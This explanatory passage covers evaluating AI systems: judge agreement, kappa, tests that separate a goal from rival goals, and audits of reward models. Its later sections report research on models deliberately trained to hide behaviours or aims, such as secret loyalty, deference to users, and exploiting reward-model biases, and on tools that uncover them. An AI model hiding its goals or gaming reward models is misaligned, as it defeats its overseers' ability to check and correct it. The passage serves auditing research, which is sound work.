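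One reason is that a stricter judge lowers every system's score. Suppose one judge accepts six of system A's documents and three of system B's. If a stricter judge rejects a third of each set, A has four and B has two, so A is still ahead. Other disagreements favour A on some searches and B on others, and over dozens of searches they mostly cancel out.

Disagreements between people don't cancel out for an AI system that has to follow one goal. If two staff members disagree about refunds for customers who are two days late, the shop may still be able to tell which of two models is better overall, but whichever model it uses has to grant or refuse each refund. If two people give the same label to 85% of replies, a model that matches one of them perfectly will match the other on only 85%.

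Voorhees regarded 65% precision at 65% recall as a practical upper limit for search systems, because that is about how well one person's choices match another's. Cormack and Grossman argue that a system and a person together can do better, because some disagreements are mistakes rather than differences about the goal. They studied Roger Christman, an archivist who had sorted 401,960 emails from a Virginia governor's administration into three categories. More than two years later, he relabelled a sample of 2,798 without seeing his first labels. The emails he put in a category both times made up an estimated 81%, 60% and 64% of those he put there at least once. Even one expert's labels are therefore only an approximate record of what that expert wants.

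Judges can also understand the same request differently. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, asked eight retrieval researchers to rejudge short passages for 43 web queries from a 2019 test. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one judge imagined a searcher who wanted to know how dysarthria, a speech disorder, would affect a brother or sister. Another imagined a medical reader who needed specific types, and rejected nearly every passage. Agreement was low across the queries, but systems ranked similarly under the old and new judgments, with a tau of about 0.9.

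Some systems based on language models did fall in the rankings under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development using this very popular test have fitted newer systems to the original judges' preferences. When they scored the new judges' labels as if a search system had produced them, the labels scored 0.81 out of 1, while the best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. A score above that level may only show that a system has learned the original judges' habits. The shop's test set will become less reliable in the same way if staff keep adjusting the examples to improve the score, so it needs new cases from time to time.

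### Comparing the system's labels with the person's

Suppose a member of staff and the shop's system separately label 100 new replies as good or bad:

| | System: good | System: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff: good** | 40 | 10 |
| **Staff: bad** | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 75 of the 100 replies. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The member of staff labels 50% of the replies good and the system labels 55% good, so if the labels were unrelated, the two would agree on 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

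kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A third measure is overlap, the number of replies both label good divided by the number at least one labels good. Here it is 40/65, or 62%.

All three measures can hide serious faults, as two other systems show:

| | Both good | Both bad | Only the system says good | Only staff say good | Agreement | Kappa | Overlap |
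|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System above | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 75% | 0.50 | 62% |
| System with errors in one direction | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 0.53 | 62% |
| System that approves everything | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 95% |

The second system approves 25 bad replies instead of 15, but its agreement and overlap are the same as the first system's and its kappa is slightly higher. The third has excellent agreement and overlap only because most of the replies it saw were good. Kappa reveals this fault but also depends on how common good replies are. If the TREC assessors' 115 disagreements were evenly split, their kappa would be about 0.5, as in the shop's example, even though their agreement was higher and their overlap lower. The shop should therefore report all four counts along with any summary. With 100 replies, the 75% agreement also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage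 points.

Labelling errors matter most when the cases of interest are rare. In a 2009 test of legal searches, assessors labelled a sample that represented more than 700,000 non-relevant documents. If they wrongly marked only 0.5% of those as relevant, the collection would appear to contain 3,500 relevant documents that no good system would return. For four of the searches, the best systems' estimated recall rose from below 20% to about 80% after a second person reviewed the disputed labels. Cormack and Grossman think ordinary error rates could explain the change.

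Before blaming the system, staff should recheck the 25 disputed replies without seeing either label, and with some undisputed replies mixed in so that they don't know which are in doubt. Cormack and Grossman simulated this approach with Christman's emails. The system learned from his first labels, and where it disagreed with them, his second labels decided. Average precision was 0.88, compared with 0.83 for his original review of every email, and recall was about the same. He would have had to read 137,000 emails per category instead of 310,000. The method can't correct errors that the person and the system share.

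### Cases that separate the goal from its rivals

Ordinary cases often don't show whether a system has learned the intended goal or a similar one. Suppose the shop wants accurate replies but suspects that its system has learned to prefer long ones. If judging by accuracy and judging by length give different labels for 2% of ordinary replies, a random sample of 100 will contain about two such replies. The shop could instead write 30 of them, some short and accurate, others long and inaccurate. Comparing the labels on these replies is more informative than asking the system to describe its goal, for the same reason that Spangher and colleagues compared labels when they tested reconstructed prompts.

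Rivals can come from confounds in the examples, mistakes on earlier tests, and biases that other developers have reported. For each rival, the shop takes a reply and changes only the suspected feature. The change may have made the reply better or worse in a way the writer didn't intend, so staff label both versions without knowing which feature is being tested.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a test of this kind for preference models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. The researchers created pairs of answers that differed in a feature suspected of biasing the models, then compared the models' choices with people's. Across all the features, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. That figure applies to pairs designed to expose biases, not to ordinary answers, but it shows that the models had often learned a goal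 other than the intended one.

### What a run of passes shows

If a system's true failure rate is f, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is

(1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 300 tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A run of 300 passes is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. More generally, after n passes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

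This limit applies only to cases like those in the test. If one message in a thousand is about gift cards, there is a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen messages include none, so the system could get every gift card question wrong and still make no errors on the test. The test cases also have to be independent, since 300 rewordings of the same request may provide little more evidence than one. And if staff disagree about a tenth of the replies, the 1% limit applies to how often the system differs from the person who labelled the test, not from the staff as a whole.

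A shorter test can be more useful if its cases are better chosen. A system that passes all 30 replies in which accuracy and length conflict could still fail up to about 10% of such replies. But a system that judged by length alone would have failed all 30, while passing 98% of the ordinary ones.

### Counting the cases that got worse

The average can improve while some cases get worse. Pseudo-relevance feedback, for example, raised average search scores but worsened the results for about a third of queries. When the shop changes its examples, it should compare the old and new versions' replies to the same messages. If 20 replies out of 100 change from bad to good and 12 change from good to bad, the share of good replies still rises by 8 percentage points.

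Some of those 12 may be due to noise. In *Towards Good Evaluation of Individual Topics*, Buckley warns that standard test collections are poor at measuring performance on a single search, because researchers designed them to measure averages over many searches. A language model can also reply differently to the same message each time. The shop should therefore run the 12 messages through both versions several times and have a second person label the results.

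The cases that remain can show what the system misinterpreted. At the 2003 workshop on search reliability, participants studied 45 searches, spending 11 to 40 person-hours on each. They read the results of six systems and discussed why each system had gone wrong. They mostly chose searches where scores were below average and varied widely between systems, so they expected different systems to fail for different reasons. The systems returned different documents but, according to Harman and Buckley, generally missed the same aspect of the request.

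One request was for countries other than the United States that were trying to protect their own species, and it included American efforts to save the spotted owl only as background. All the systems emphasised the owl and the United States. In a search about observing the oceans from space, all the systems gave too little weight to the oceans. The participants thought existing techniques could significantly improve the results of well over half of the searches if a system could recognise which problem it had.

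These shared failures make agreement between several AI systems weak evidence that any of them has learned the goal. The workshop also showed that a convincing explanation of a failure can be wrong. Participants often thought a system had done badly because it gave a particular word too little weight. They could check this against a query that a program had optimised using all the known relevant documents, and were surprised by how often their explanation didn't match it. If the shop thinks a missing kind of example caused a failure, it should check by adding examples of that kind, changing nothing else, and rerunning the test.

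### Auditing what a model has learned

Staff can write cases that distinguish the intended goal from a rival goal only if they have thought of that rival. They can use audits to look for the others. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to propose and refine possible biases in a reward model. They found that the reward model favoured answers with made-up content and answers with redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to test for.

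*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for finding possible biases in a reward model. The method starts with 50 pairs of answers and suggests reasons for the reward model's choices. It keeps a reason only if people preferred the other answer and if changing the suspected feature in each direction affects the reward model's scores as predicted. Without the first check, the method could mistake a legitimate preference for a bias, and without the second, it could accept a plausible explanation based on a feature that doesn't affect the scores. The language model GPT-5.5 then combines and filters the remaining reasons into a final list of possible biases.

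A reward model that does well on a standard benchmark still needs an audit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persist in strong reward models. The five models tested included the leader on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark.

A model that writes answers is harder to audit, because an auditor has to find the situations in which an unwanted behaviour appears. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured in *AuditBench* how often an AI investigator can identify such behaviours. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained the models not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits.

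The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having another model write many different openings for the audited model to continue. Steering the audited model with a vector for honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. Tools also differed in which traits they helped the investigator find. With ordinary questions alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but deference to users in only 17. When it could also read conversations from an automated testing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 and deference to users in 41.

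Models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models. The tool helped much less with the demonstration-trained models, and hardly at all when their training had also penalised confessions. This is a disadvantage of specifying a goal by demonstration, though Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained all these models to hide what they had learned. A confound that the shop's model picked up by accident would probably be easier to find.

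Developers who still have the original model can compare it with the trained one. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely. The researchers tried it on a model trained to hold and hide 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, including that they favour recipes containing chocolate. The method found words connected with individual beliefs, and "AI" was among the top results, which pointed to their common theme. Different collections of text revealed different beliefs, so the method can miss a behaviour if the text doesn't bring it out.

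A model's activations can provide evidence that conversation with it doesn't. Anthropic trained a version of Llama 3.3 with a similar hidden aim, to please reward models. Simple methods that relied only on the model's answers failed to uncover the aim. But a sparse autoencoder revealed a feature related to reinforcement learning that was active when the model exploited reward models' biases. The researchers already knew about the aim, so they couldn't say whether the feature would have led an auditor to it.

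### A checklist

| Check | Sign of a problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test on unseen cases, including some the system rejected. | It does well on the examples but worse on new cases. | Add examples of the kinds of case it gets wrong. If any come from the test, replace them there with new cases. |
| Have two people label the test separately, and relabel some of it later. | People disagree with each other, or with their earlier labels, about as often as the system disagrees with them. | Settle the disputed cases and write down the reasons before changing the examples. |
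| Count both kinds of error. | The more harmful kind is common. | Relabel the disputed cases. Add counterexamples if the system approves too much, and positive examples if it rejects too much. |
| Test cases where the goal and a rival give different answers. | The system follows the rival. | Add examples that contradict the rival. If the system already has many, state the rule as well, or change the training method or model. |
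| List the kinds of case behind a run of passes. | An important kind is rare or missing. | Test it separately, and have a person handle such cases until then. |
| Compare each case before and after a change. | Some cases get worse each time they are run. | Undo the change, or apply it only to the kinds of case it helps. |
| Audit for behaviour that nobody listed. | An irrelevant feature affects the result. | Write separating cases for it, then look for the same feature in the examples and balance it. |
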